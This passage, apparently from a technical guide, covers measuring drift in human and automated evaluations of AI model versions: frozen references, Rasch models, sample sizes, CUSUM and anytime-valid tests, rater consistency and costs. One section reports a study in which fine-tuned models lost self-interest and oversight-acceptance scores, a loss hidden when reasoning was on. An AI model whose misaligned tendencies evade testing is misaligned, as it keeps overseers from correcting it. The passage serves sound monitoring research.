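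However, a list of events can miss a fault that nobody expected. While micro1 was testing changes to its agent before release, reviewers' average overall impression fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10, yet scores on the nine-part checklist barely changed. Almost all these scores came from one reviewer, who might have become harsher, but impressions of the released agent stayed flat over the same weeks. The reviewers had probably noticed something the checklist did not cover. An overall rating can reveal such a fault, and reviewers can describe it in a free-text note.

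Each round should also include a few items that test the evaluators. Graham and colleagues gave each worker 100 translations, of which ten were deliberately damaged copies and ten were exact repeats, with at least 40 other items between each copy and its original. Only 58% of the workers who rated fluency could reliably tell damaged translations from intact ones. Nearly all of those who could were also consistent on the repeats. In a study that runs for months, a falling detection rate for damaged answers would suggest that evaluators are paying less attention.

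### Long sessions and the time between rounds

Some faults take time to appear, like the Claude Code error that appeared only after an hour's break and GPT-4o's decline after about the seventh turn of a conversation. So some evaluators should use one version for several days on their own work, leave sessions and resume them later, and write a short note each day.

These evaluators can't repeat the same week with another version. Instead, half can use the new version first and its predecessor second, while the others do the reverse. What people learn about writing prompts in the first week then helps both versions about equally, so user adaptation is less likely to be mistaken for an improvement in the model. A further group can use the frozen model as a control. Long sessions produce few observations, so they are better for finding faults than for estimating how common those faults are. The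 evidence for using long sessions comes from incidents like these two rather than from trials comparing them with shorter tests.

A company may also need rounds between its own updates. Most of the measured movement in Zhang and Esposito's index happened between logged releases of the interview agent, including a jump in late May that no release explained. They estimate that after about five weeks without a new batch, the firm could no longer tell whether a change as large as its biggest release effect had occurred. The 95% interval runs from one to 21 weeks, so the figure is a poor guide for anyone else, but other companies can use the same reasoning. When each round is large enough to leave little sampling error, the best interval in their model is

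**√[2 × cost of a round / (cost of uncertainty × drift rate)].**

The drift rate here is the variance that unexplained movement adds each week. If it is four times as large, rounds should be twice as frequent. If a model gets new weights every few hours, the company must also set aside one checkpoint for the whole round, or its evaluators will judge a mixture of versions.

### Estimating severity with the Rasch model

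Simple subtraction treats the evaluators as one group. A rotating panel also calls for an estimate of each person's severity, which the many-facet Rasch model can provide, as it did for the Finnish examiners. In an introduction to the method, Eckes (2009), in *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement*, explains that it adds further variables, or facets, to the two that the basic Rasch model usually includes. A version for repeated evaluation, with a separate severity for each evaluator in each round, is

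**log [P(score *k*) / P(score *k* − 1)] = θᵥ − δᵢ − αⱼₜ − τₖ.**

The left side is the log-odds that an evaluator gives a particular score rather than the one below it. On the right, θᵥ is the quality of version *v*, δᵢ is the difficulty of prompt *i*, αⱼₜ is the severity of evaluator *j* in round *t*, and τₖ is the threshold between the two scores. The first three correspond to *Q*, *D* and *S*, all measured in units called logits.

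As in the Finnish study, the equation can't separate quality from severity without links in the data, in this case links between rounds. If every evaluator and every version in round four is new, adding 0.3 to all of that round's severities and qualities leaves every predicted score the same. A frozen reference removes the ambiguity because its θ must be the same in every round, so higher severities would lower its predicted scores.

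The same invented figures can be analysed with a Rasch model, with "acceptable" as the higher of two scores. Acceptance of the reference fell from 84.0% to 78.9%, or from 1.66 to 1.32 logits, so the evaluators became 0.34 logits stricter. That change alone would have raised rejections of the live model from 15.0% to 19.9%. The observed rate was 21.0%, so 1.1 points are attributed to the model, compared with 0.9 by subtraction. The results differ because subtraction assumes that drift changes both models' rejection rates by the same number of percentage points, while the Rasch model assumes that it changes them by the same number of logits.

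Common items can link evaluators as well as rounds. *Determining the influence of different linking patterns* analyses a medical exam in which eight groups of examiners mostly saw different students. Each examiner scored 12 to 15 students in person, and the organisers also invited examiners to score four filmed performances, which allowed comparisons between groups.

A single common item is an unreliable way to link two scales. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) compared how people and language models rated hate speech by shifting the two scales until one survey question matched. Some of the milder questions then had similar spacing on both scales, but the questions about violence and genocide did not. With several common items, a company can check whether they all shift by similar amounts. If most stored answers lose 0.3 logits but the long ones lose a full logit, the evaluators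 have probably changed their criteria as well as their severity. Sachdeva and Boudol stress that researchers in the Rasch tradition treat such misfit as information about the items or raters and do not adjust the model to hide it.

The model can handle large panels. *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')* applied it to 142,030 marks from 1,259 examiners of doctors, but warns that it can't capture interactions, such as an examiner who is strict only at certain stations. The interview study had such an interaction. One reviewer gave lower checklist scores but flagged fewer critical failures, so the researchers estimated severity separately for each part of the form. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses a simpler equation for ratings of summaries, with one severity per rater and a separate term for each dimension of quality.

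Ordinary versions of the model also assume that a rater's severity stays constant throughout rating. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) criticises this assumption because raters may change as they work and earlier items may affect later ratings. *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* lets a rater's severity in each period depend on their severity in the previous period.

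Raters may drift in ways other than severity, and different raters may drift differently. *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time* (Myford and Wolfe, 2009) found that some raters of an American literature exam changed in accuracy as scoring progressed, while others changed in how they used the scale. Fatigue is particularly hard to detect afterwards. In simulations in *Detecting differential rater functioning over time (DRIFT)* (Wolfe, Moulder and Myford), the paper's detection method found practice or fatigue effects more than half the time only when they were very large, so it is safer to limit each rater's workload from the start.

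### When the reference stops working

Providers retire old models, sometimes before a study ends. If the company uses one as a reference, it should introduce a replacement early enough for evaluators to judge both models over several rounds. Each replacement adds error. If the link between each reference and the next has an independent standard error of 0.5 points, four links together have a standard error of 1.0 points. A model with published weights is a safer reference than a hosted one because the company can run it itself. Stored answers last longest, but evaluators can't use them with new prompts.

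A reference can also become too weak. If evaluators already reject almost all its answers, its rejection rate can barely rise when they become harsher, and a strong live model will beat it so often that the comparisons provide little information. The gap in quality also makes it misleading to subtract the rise in the reference's rejection rate from the live model's rate. Suppose that evaluators initially reject only 2% of the live model's answers, while the reference again goes from 16.0% to 21.1%. Under the Rasch model, the same increase in severity would raise the live model's rejection rate only to 2.8%. If the rate actually rose to 7.1%, subtracting 5.1 points would hide a serious regression by suggesting that nothing had changed. Using references of several strengths reduces this risk, provided that at least one stays close to the live model in quality.

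Evaluators may recognise the reference by its style or outdated knowledge and mark it down for being old. If its answers are stored and reused, evaluators may also remember an earlier verdict and repeat it, which makes their standard look steadier than it is. If the store is large enough, the company can show each person a given answer only once. At the end of a round, it can also ask evaluators to guess which answers came from the oldest version. If they guess right more often than chance, the judging was not fully blind, and the correction may reflect their opinion of old models as well as their current standard.

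## Telling a real change from chance

Even with a frozen reference, fixed prompts and a blind panel, two rounds of judging an unchanged model will give slightly different results. Before a company blames an update for a lower score, it needs to know how large a difference chance alone could produce.

### How many comparisons a round needs

Suppose evaluators compare a new version with its predecessor side by side. If the two are equally good, each should win half of the decisive comparisons, meaning those that don't end in a tie. To detect a departure of *d* from that even split, the company needs about

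**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / d²**

decisive comparisons. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, counting departures in either direction. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which is the chance of detecting a real departure of size *d*. The 0.25 is the variance of a single comparison when either version is equally likely to win.

| True win rate of the new version | Decisive comparisons needed |
|---|---|
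| 40% or 60% | 196 |
| 45% or 55% | 784 |
| 47% or 53% | about 2,180 |
| 49% or 51% | 19,600 |

Halving the departure from a 50% win rate quadruples the number of comparisons needed. Ties raise it further. If a fifth of comparisons end in a tie, detecting a five-point departure takes 980 comparisons in all. With only 100 decisive comparisons, the smallest departure a company can reliably detect is 14 points, such as a 64% win rate. In the earlier example of ten updates that each win 49% of the time, no affordable test would detect the loss from a single update, but 196 comparisons between the latest version and the starting version could reveal the total loss.

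The formula relies on a normal approximation, which can fail in small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that the usual error bars are often far too small with fewer than a few hundred data points. For example, if a specialist panel accepts all 50 answers it reads, the formula gives a standard error of zero. But a version that gives unacceptable answers 5% of the time would still have all 50 accepted about 8% of the time.

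### Pairing the answers

A side-by-side comparison already puts both versions on the same prompt. Companies that collect absolute verdicts can do the same and analyse the difference on each prompt, as Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends. The variance of the average difference is then

**[Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)] / n.**

The covariance is positive when both versions tend to do badly on the same prompts, and subtracting it removes much of the noise from the choice of prompts. In the earlier example of a hidden regression, an update repaired 80 of 1,000 prompts and broke 60. If the two versions' results are treated as separate samples, the two-point gain has a standard error of 1.75 points. Pairing the results by prompt reduces this to 1.18 points. Separate samples would need about 2,200 prompts per version to be as precise. Even with pairing, chance alone would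 produce a gap of two points or more about 9% of the time.

The rest of the noise comes partly from the model, which may answer the same prompt well once and badly the next. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, estimated the effect on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems. For typical models, a difference in scores had to reach about 11 points to be significant without pairing and about 8 points with it. Pairing and averaging many answers to each problem lowered the threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

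Averaging several answers to each prompt adds little expense when a program marks them, but a human panel has to be paid for every judgement. With Miller's illustrative variances, judging one answer from each version on 1,000 prompts gives a standard error of 2.1 points. Judging ten answers from each version on 100 prompts requires the same number of judgements but gives a standard error of 3.8 points. A panel should therefore usually judge more prompts rather than more answers per prompt.

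### When 5,000 judgements are worth 100

The sample-size formula also assumes each judgement is independent. An evaluator who likes short answers will keep favouring the terser version, so their fiftieth judgement adds less information than a new evaluator's first. Likewise, if 20 people compare the same two answers to one prompt, the company learns a lot about that prompt but little about the others.

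Statisticians call such groups clusters. If each evaluator makes *m* judgements, and any two judgements by the same person have correlation ρ, the effective number is roughly

**n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].**

If 28 people each make 28 comparisons, and judgements by the same person have a correlation of only 0.05, the 784 comparisons carry about as much information as 334 independent ones. The smallest departure the company can reliably detect then grows from 5 points to 7.7. With only five evaluators and the same correlation, the effective number of comparisons cannot exceed 5/0.05 = 100, however many judgements each evaluator makes.

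Miller found effects of this kind in automated benchmarks. One reading test has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and allowing for the shared passages made the standard error three times as large. On another test the increase was just 10%, so the size of the effect has to be estimated from each test's data. The standard correction also needs a reasonable number of clusters, so a company with five evaluators can't fix its study design by changing the formula. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) points out that clustered standard errors remain too small when there are few clusters, and that pilot studies are usually too small to estimate the correlation within clusters well.

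*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) examined evaluations that use automated judges. Ordinary standard errors ignore the uncertainty that comes from the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions. In the paper's safety and ideology applications, they were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones, so the true uncertainty was two to three times what they implied. Adding items widened this gap, because it shrank the error bars without reducing the error from the choice of judge. In the safety data, terms involving the judge accounted for 73% of the variance in the average.

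Those percentages describe automated judges and are weak evidence about people. But the method behind them comes from generalizability theory, which psychologists use to decide how many raters, items and occasions a study needs. A company can run the same analysis on a pilot round in which several evaluators judge the same answers. If it cares only about the opinions of one fixed panel, it can leave out the variation between possible panels, but companies usually want to know about users, who are not on the panel.

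### Fifty-two looks a year

Testing at the 5% level means accepting one false alarm in 20 tests of an unchanged model. A company that runs an independent test every week will have at least one false alarm in a year with probability

**1 − 0.95⁵² = 93%,**

and should expect two or three.

A related error is to check a single test as its data arrive and stop when the result becomes significant. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015) explain in *Always Valid Inference* that someone who can wait indefinitely will eventually reach significance, even when the two versions are identical. Continuous checking can more than double the false-alarm rate within 10,000 observations.

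Automated monitoring makes this easy to do by accident. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, simulated a common practice, retesting the recent average after every new score. When nothing had changed, the practice raised a false alarm in 75% of runs on one dataset and 67% on another. On the first dataset, 16 of 60 runs with a real change set off the alarm before the change, which would have looked like unusually quick detection on a dashboard.

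The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% among the year's tests. Each weekly test then has a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%, and 1.96 in the sample-size formula becomes 3.30. Keeping 80% power for a five-point departure takes about 1,710 decisive comparisons a week instead of 784. This is wasteful because each test leaves out the data from earlier weeks.

### Control charts and cumulative sums

Factories have faced this problem for a century. In the 1920s Walter Shewhart of Bell Labs invented the control chart, which plots each new measurement between two limits. For a weekly win rate against a frozen reference, the limits are

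**p₀ ± 3√[p₀(1 − p₀)/n],**

where *p₀* is the usual win rate and *n* the number of decisive comparisons a week. By the figures in SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)*, an unchanged process crosses such limits about once in 370 measurements, or once in seven years of weekly rounds.

However, the chart detects small changes slowly. With 400 comparisons a week and a usual win rate of 50%, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points and the limits are 42.5% and 57.5%. If an update permanently lowers the win rate to 47.5%, the chart takes 44 weeks on average to raise an alarm.

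A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is faster because it keeps adding up small shortfalls. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954. To detect a fall, the company calculates each week

**Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + p₀ − xₜ − k)**

and investigates when *S* exceeds a threshold *h*. Here *xₜ* is the week's win rate, and *k* is an allowance for ordinary variation, usually half the shift that the company wants to detect. A good week lowers the sum, though never below zero, so a model can't build up credit against a later decline.

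In the invented example below, *k* is half a standard error (1.25 points) and *h* is five standard errors (12.5 points). The model gets worse after week 3.

| Week | Win rate | Shortfall minus allowance | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.0% | −2.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 48.5% | +0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 50.5% | −1.75 | 0 |
| 4 | 47.0% | +1.75 | 1.75 |
| 5 | 48.0% | +0.75 | 2.50 |
| 6 | 46.0% | +2.75 | 5.25 |
| 7 | 47.5% | +1.25 | 6.50 |
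| 8 | 46.5% | +2.25 | 8.75 |
| 9 | 48.5% | +0.25 | 9.00 |
| 10 | 45.5% | +3.25 | 12.25 |
| 11 | 47.0% | +1.75 | 14.00 (alarm) |

No single week in the table is significant at the 5% level, let alone outside the control limits. The sum still passes the threshold of 12.5 in week 11. It was last at zero in week 3, which suggests the fall began around then. If a second sum is added to track rises, a standard approximation puts false alarms about 470 weeks apart, and the CUSUM would detect a lasting fall of one standard error in about ten weeks. The control chart gives false alarms more often and takes over four times as long to detect the same fall. Lowering the CUSUM's threshold to four standard errors would cut the delay to about eight weeks but produce a false alarm about every 170 weeks.

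These figures depend on the right standard error. If each week's panel is new and clustering makes the true standard error 5 points instead of 2.5, the same chart will raise a false alarm about every 14 weeks. An error in the usual win rate is just as harmful, because the sum adds it up every week as if it were drift. Using the same version as both the live model and the frozen reference at the start avoids this error, since their win rate must then be 50%.

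### Tests that allow any number of looks

Another family of methods lets the company check after every comparison and stop whenever it likes. These methods can be understood as a series of bets. The bettor starts with one unit of money, which grows by 10% each time the old version wins and shrinks by 10% each time the new version wins. If the versions are equally good, gains and losses are equally likely, so the bettor expects no profit. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units to 1 in 20, however many comparisons follow. The company can therefore raise an alarm at 20 units and keep its false-alarm rate at or below 5%.

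Each multiplier is a ratio of two probabilities. If the old version's true win rate is 55%, its wins are 0.55/0.50 = 1.1 times as likely as under an even split, and its losses are 0.45/0.50 = 0.9 times as likely. The running product of these multipliers is therefore a likelihood ratio, which measures how much better a 55% win rate explains the data than no change does. If the true rate is 55%, the product takes about 600 comparisons on average to reach 20.

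But at a true rate of 52%, this particular bet tends to lose money and may never detect the change. Johari and colleagues avoid having to guess the size of the effect by averaging the likelihood ratio over many possible sizes:

**Λₙ = ∫ [probability of the data if the effect is θ / probability if there is none] dH(θ).**

*H* sets the weight of each effect size, and the test signals a change when Λₙ reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% test. With enough data, the test detects an effect of any size. A commercial A/B-testing platform adopted it in 2015, and *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes a related system at Adobe.

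On Li's unchanged streams, a betting test raised false alarms in about 3% of runs. It detected a slight shift in the scores, caused by swapping one automated judge for another, in 97% of runs on one dataset and 83% on the other. A test related to the CUSUM, with its threshold set on separate drift-free data, had a similarly low false alarm rate but detected the shift in only 8% and 40% of runs. This comparison covers one kind of data stream, so it doesn't establish that betting tests are generally better.

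If a model stays stable for months, the money in the simple version tends to dwindle, and if it has fallen to 0.01, it must grow 2,000-fold before the alarm sounds. A CUSUM avoids this delay because it never drops below zero. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) mentions "e-detectors", which adapt the betting idea to detect a change that starts at an unknown time. All of these methods still need independent evidence. If one evaluator with a strong preference supplies 50 comparisons in a row, that preference alone can multiply the money.

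### Testing the test

A company can calculate the expected noise with formulas, but it can also measure it. In October 2026, Jerry Kaplan of Stanford University measured this noise for small changes in a model's tendencies, in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. He studied two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The main tests covered self-interest, acceptance of human oversight and refusal of harmful requests, and an automated judge labelled nearly all the answers.

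Kaplan first compared each model, including each retrained variant, with itself. Each model answered all the questions twice, so the true difference between its two sets of answers was zero. On self-interest, the 95% interval excluded zero in 2 of 40 comparisons, the number expected by chance. A much higher number would have meant that the intervals were too narrow.

He then created drift of known strength by training copies of the models on 6,000 medical questions and varying the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. To isolate the effect of the harmful answers, he used a copy trained only on correct answers as the control. For each comparison he reported the smallest drift that the test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84, as before). On self-interest, the smallest detectable drift ranged from about 3 to 11 points, depending mainly on the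 model and whether it reasoned before answering.

In a preliminary run, the overall score hid a large fall in one trait. Averaged across seven traits, the change in a fully contaminated model was −2.6 points, with an interval from −8.2 to +2.4, but self-interest alone had fallen by about 18 points. Kaplan had picked out that trait for its large fall, and the largest result in a long list is usually partly luck, so he wrote new questions and measured it again. The second estimate was a fall of 12 points.

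Reasoning before answering hid even more of the change. When three-quarters of the training answers were harmful, Qwen's self-interest score was only 1.2 points below the control with reasoning on, but the same weights scored 30.4 points below with it off. In a separate experiment, about 256 tokens of reasoning were enough to remove most of the difference. This is partly because reasoning pushed even the control close to a perfect score, but that ceiling can't account for a 30-point gap. An evaluator who tests only the default setting could therefore pass a model that behaves quite differently when someone turns reasoning off to save money.

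Kaplan also put bounds on his negative results. With reasoning on, he could say the 75% model was within 3 points of the control on self-interest, which is more informative than "no significant change". But he calculated these bounds after the experiments, and they don't account for differences of up to about 3 points between servers. He did not test larger models, providers' own updates or deliberate concealment.

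Much of this procedure would work with human evaluators. A company can give them two sets of answers from the same version, labelled as different versions, and check that neither set wins more often than chance would explain. If it already plants damaged answers to check evaluators' attention, it can vary the share of damaged answers to learn how small a change the panel detects. It can also report a bound on the size of any change the comparisons may have missed. If 784 decisive comparisons split evenly, the 90% interval for the win rate extends 2.9 percentage points either side of 50%, and with 100 comparisons it extends 8.2 points.

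Kaplan's advice to spend money on more questions rather than a better judge is less likely to apply to human evaluation. His automated judge gave the same label 98.5% of the time when it rescored the same answers, so more questions improved precision more than a better judge would have. People are less consistent, so a human panel may gain more from extra evaluators. Kaplan also argues that a judge's biases cancel when it treats both versions alike. With people, this holds only if they judge both versions in the same round.

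### Missed drift against false alarms

For a given amount of data, a company can reduce false alarms only by missing more real changes. With 784 decisive comparisons, a test at the 5% level detects a five-point departure 80% of the time. A test at the 1% level detects it only 59% of the time, and would need about 1,170 comparisons to reach 80%.

The right balance between false alarms and missed changes depends partly on how often models change. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* found 37 suspected changes at 189 hosted models in a little over four months, or roughly one per model every 20 months. If a model has a 1% chance of changing in a given week, and a weekly test has a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, only about 14% of its alarms will reflect real changes. That share is much higher for a company that retrains its model every week.

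Requiring a second significant result on fresh data cuts the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.25%, but the chance of catching a real change of the size the test was designed to detect falls from 80% to 64%. For serious faults, a company may prefer to act on the first alarm and use the second test to decide whether to reverse the action.

Tracking many traits makes the choice harder. If 20 independent traits are each tested at the 5% level, an unchanged model has a 64% chance per round of triggering at least one false alarm. Dividing the 5% among the traits keeps that chance to at most 5%, but with 784 comparisons per trait, the power to detect a five-point fall in one trait drops to 41%. Some methods instead limit the expected share of alarms that are false. They lose less power but let more false alarms through.

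Combining the traits into one score avoids the extra tests but creates the problem Kaplan found. If one of the 20 traits falls by 10 points and the rest stay the same, the average falls by half a point. A test of the combined score detects that change only 24% of the time, while separate tests with the stricter threshold detect it more than 99% of the time. If every trait falls by one point, the combined test detects the change 71% of the time, while at least one of the separate tests detects a change only about 13% of the time. A company that wants to catch both kinds of drift has to run both kinds of test and divide its allowance for false alarms between them.

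## How consistent repeated human judgements are, and what they cost

The sample sizes above are based on noise that includes evaluators' inconsistency. A company planning a year-long study needs to know where that inconsistency comes from, because some kinds only make a trend harder to see, while others can distort it. Two evaluators may disagree, one evaluator may contradict their own earlier verdict, and a study may produce a different result when another team repeats it.

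### Agreement between evaluators

The simplest measure is the share of answers on which two evaluators give the same verdict. It flatters panels that accept nearly everything, since two people who each accept 90% of answers at random will agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

**κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).**

*Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, discusses how unbalanced labels affect them. This problem is serious when a model improves. If each evaluator misjudges one answer in 20 at random, two evaluators will agree on 90.5% of answers however good the model is. But κ falls from 0.81 when half the answers are acceptable to 0.45 when 95% are. A company that plotted κ across updates could therefore mistake an improvement in the model for carelessness among its evaluators.

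Much disagreement between people is also stable. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) traced disagreement in a case study largely to lasting tendencies of individual annotators, and to pairs of annotators who regularly sided with or against each other. These differences distort a trend when an evaluator leaves. If evaluators' personal averages have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, replacing one member of a five-person panel typically shifts the panel's average by about 0.14 points, and replacing all five shifts it by about 0.32.

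### The same person, two weeks later

Researchers seldom check whether people give the same judgement when asked again. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) searched more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found 56 that reported such a check. They then paid crowd workers to label 50 short texts for each of four tasks and to relabel them two weeks later.

| Task | Two people agree | One person agrees with themselves |
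|---|---|---|
| Is the text offensive? | 68.3% | 74.4% |
| Is it positive, negative or objective? | 63.6% | 69.2% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 58.6% | 72.6% |
| Does a word refer to something? | 76.2% | 80.5% |
| Overall | 66.7% | 74.2% |

Participants changed about a quarter of their own labels over two weeks, and none repeated more than 81.5% of them. Much of the apparent disagreement between people may come from this same inconsistency. The study was small, with 16 people in the final results, and the researchers picked texts on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so labels should be more consistent on ordinary texts.

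In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), the sole annotator, who also wrote the paper, labelled the grammar of medieval Latin documents and made the same decision at least 99.3% of the time when nearly identical wording came up again weeks or months later. The paper calls this an upper bound because it is easiest to be consistent when wording repeats. When a person sorted news articles by topic twice for *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (2024), self-agreement was about 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance. For *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and named the function of each. Months later, the same expert divided the texts in much the same places but named the segments differently.

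Random inconsistency flattens differences between versions. Suppose an evaluator has a settled preference between two answers but reports the opposite with probability *e* on any occasion. Self-agreement is then *A* = 1 − 2*e*(1 − *e*), so the 74.4% for offensive language, a task with two labels, implies that *e* is about 15%. The observed departure from an even split shrinks by the factor 1 − 2*e*, or about 0.7. A version that people would prefer 55% of the time on settled reflection wins only 53.5% of the recorded votes, and the comparisons needed to detect its lead grow by

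**1 / (2*A* − 1),**

from 784 to about 1,600.

Self-disagreement also complicates the re-marking of stored answers. If evaluators judge 100 old answers again, some 25 verdicts may change even if nobody's standard has moved. If standards have drifted, most of the changes should go in the same direction. A split of 13 new rejections and 12 new acceptances is no evidence of drift, but a split of 19 to 6 would arise by chance only about 1.5% of the time. Self-disagreement probably increases with longer gaps between markings, since two earlier studies described by Abercrombie and colleagues found that consistency fell as the interval grew.

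### Running a whole study again

ReproHum, a project involving language-processing laboratories in many countries, had teams repeat published human evaluations as closely as they could. Many of the results appeared through ReproNLP, a series of shared exercises whose last report is Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025), *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*. Four of its cases show how widely the outcomes vary.

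| What people judged | Original scores | Scores on repetition | Pairs of systems in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability of questions and answers about children's stories, 1–5 | 4.71, 4.08, 4.95 | 3.85, 3.14, 4.38 | 3 of 3 |
| Scientific definitions that both evaluators found wrong | 16%, 33%, 67% | 57%, 51%, 54% | 1 of 3 |
| Whether a rewritten sentence kept its meaning, 0–100 | 69.7 to 90.3 | 45.8 to 74.8 | 6 of 15 |
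| Which of two texts is closer in meaning to a third, −100 to 100 | 58, −6, −12, −39 | 57, −3, −9, −46 | 6 of 6 |

In the readability study, a new group of five people scored the three systems 0.79 points lower on average but ranked them in the same order. A company that recruited a new panel for each update could see its scores fall by that much even if its model hadn't changed. In the study of rewritten sentences, the system that came first in the original evaluation came last when the evaluation was repeated.

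Belz and colleagues measure how much scores differ between repeated studies with a coefficient of variation adjusted for small samples. When the scale starts at zero, the coefficient for two studies is almost exactly the difference between their scores as a percentage of their average. They call values up to about 10 good, up to about 30 medium and anything higher poor. By those limits, 8 of the 26 evaluations repeated between 2023 and 2025 were good, 13 medium and 5 poor.

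Relative verdicts reproduced somewhat better than absolute ones, with an average coefficient of 16 against 23, and larger panels usually gave more consistent results than small ones. These effects are hard to separate because studies using relative verdicts also tended to have larger panels. One absolute evaluation, with 60 people and a seven-point scale, had a coefficient of only 3.4. The two worst results came from asking people to count things, such as contradicted facts. Low counts exaggerate variation expressed as a percentage, but one of these tasks reproduced badly even with well over 100 evaluators.

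A failed repetition can reflect the panel's tendencies as well as a weak original result. Dinkar, Abercrombie and Rieser, in *ReproHum #0927-03*, could not reproduce a fluency evaluation, and their participants were more inclined than the original ones to prefer one of the responses. Loakman and Lin (2024), in *ReproHum #0087-01*, repeated a ranking of fact-check explanations, and their scores differed slightly but supported the original study's main conclusions.

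### What wears on a standing panel

Using the same people each time avoids much of this variation, but some drop out. Of the 30 crowd workers who began Abercrombie and colleagues' first task, 16 finished both rounds of all four tasks. If a panel of 30 lost people at that rate between rounds, two or three would remain after four intervals. A company that offers regular, well-paid work should keep more people. The workers who stayed may also have been more careful than those who left, in which case the self-agreement of the whole original group was below 74%.

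Fatigue raises the cost of evaluation. If evaluators' attention drops to 80%, as in the earlier example, the panel needs 56% more comparisons for the same statistical power. Doubling everyone's shift may save money on recruitment but lose it again on the extra comparisons.

Annotators also change with experience, and this can look like either improvement or drift. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) describes a useful check, in which annotators label the same texts before and after a long labelling job. A company can run this check with stored answers whenever it trains new annotators.

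A newer risk is that evaluators hand the work to a chatbot, which ordinary quality checks may reward. In the study of news topics, GPT-4o's self-agreement was 0.93 against the person's 0.80, so a worker who pasted every item into a model could look unusually reliable. A language model may also spot the damaged answers that a company plants to test attention. A more serious problem is that the panel's standard would depend partly on somebody else's updates to the chatbot. If 30% of evaluators relied on a model that became 0.3 standard deviations more lenient, the panel's average would rise by 0.09 standard deviations without any change in the evaluators' own views. Unusually fast work, near-perfect consistency and identical verdicts from several workers on close cases justify further checks, but none of them proves that a worker used a chatbot.

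### What one round costs

Published accounts often give a pay standard but not the cost per judgement. Abercrombie and colleagues report paying more than their local living wage, and the ReproHum teams used a common procedure for setting fair pay. OpenAI's description of its expert testers gives no costs. The prices below are therefore invented, and a company can substitute its own.

Suppose 30 evaluators earn $30 an hour and spend four minutes on each comparison, so each one costs $2. If a fifth of comparisons end in ties, detecting a five-point departure from an even split takes 980 comparisons. The panel also compares the new version with a frozen reference, and spends a further fifth of its judging time on checks. A third of its members change between rounds. A researcher costs $80 an hour.

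| | First round | Each later round |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment, at $40 a person | $1,200 | $400 |
| Two hours of paid training | $1,800 | $600 |
| New version against its predecessor | $1,960 | $1,960 |
| New version against the frozen reference | $1,960 | $1,960 |
| Damaged answers, repeats and stored answers | $784 | $784 |
| Preparation and analysis | $3,200 | $1,600 |
| Total | $10,904 | $7,304 |

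Measuring evaluator drift requires the frozen reference and the checks, which take up more than a third of a later round. The total is an optimistic estimate, because dozens of judgements by the same person are not fully independent.

A year of quarterly rounds costs about $33,000, monthly rounds $91,000 and weekly rounds $383,000. A weekly panel would lose fewer members between rounds, but this would save little because recruitment and training make up only a seventh of the cost. Evaluating a model with a new checkpoint every five hours would cost $12.8 million a year and require about 31 people to be judging around the clock. The company could instead spread each month's comparisons over its weekly rounds. Each round could then reliably detect only departures of about ten points or more, so the company would have to accumulate evidence over several weeks, as a CUSUM does, and would detect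 smaller departures later.

### Stretching a small human sample

An automated judge costs far less. Li gives a price of $0.00156 for a call to a strong judge, so 10,000 verdicts cost about $16, the same as eight human comparisons in the example above. The judge's average may be biased, but a small human sample can measure the bias. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this method, prediction-powered inference, in *Science*, in 2023. In its basic form,

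**estimate = judge's mean over many answers + mean of (human − judge) on the answers both scored.**

Suppose the judge accepts 82% of 10,000 answers. On a separate random sample of 400, the judge accepts 80% and people accept 74%, which is 6 points lower. The estimated human acceptance rate is then 82 − 6 = 76%. The human sample alone would have given 74%. The estimate is higher because the judge's acceptance rate happened to be 2 points lower on the 400 answers than on the 10,000.

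The gain in precision depends on how often the two disagree about individual answers:

**variance ≈ Var(judge) / *N* + Var(human − judge) / *n*,**

where *N* is the large sample and *n* the small one. If people and the judge disagree on 14% of the 400 answers, the standard error is 1.9 points, compared with 2.2 for the human sample alone. The $16 has made 400 human judgements worth about 540. If they disagree on only 6%, always because the judge is too generous, the 400 are worth more than 1,200. At 20% disagreement the basic estimate is slightly less precise than the human average. A refinement called PPI++ avoids that loss by giving the judge less weight when its verdicts follow the human ones poorly. In the example with 14% disagreement, a well-chosen weight would raise the value of the sample to about 630.

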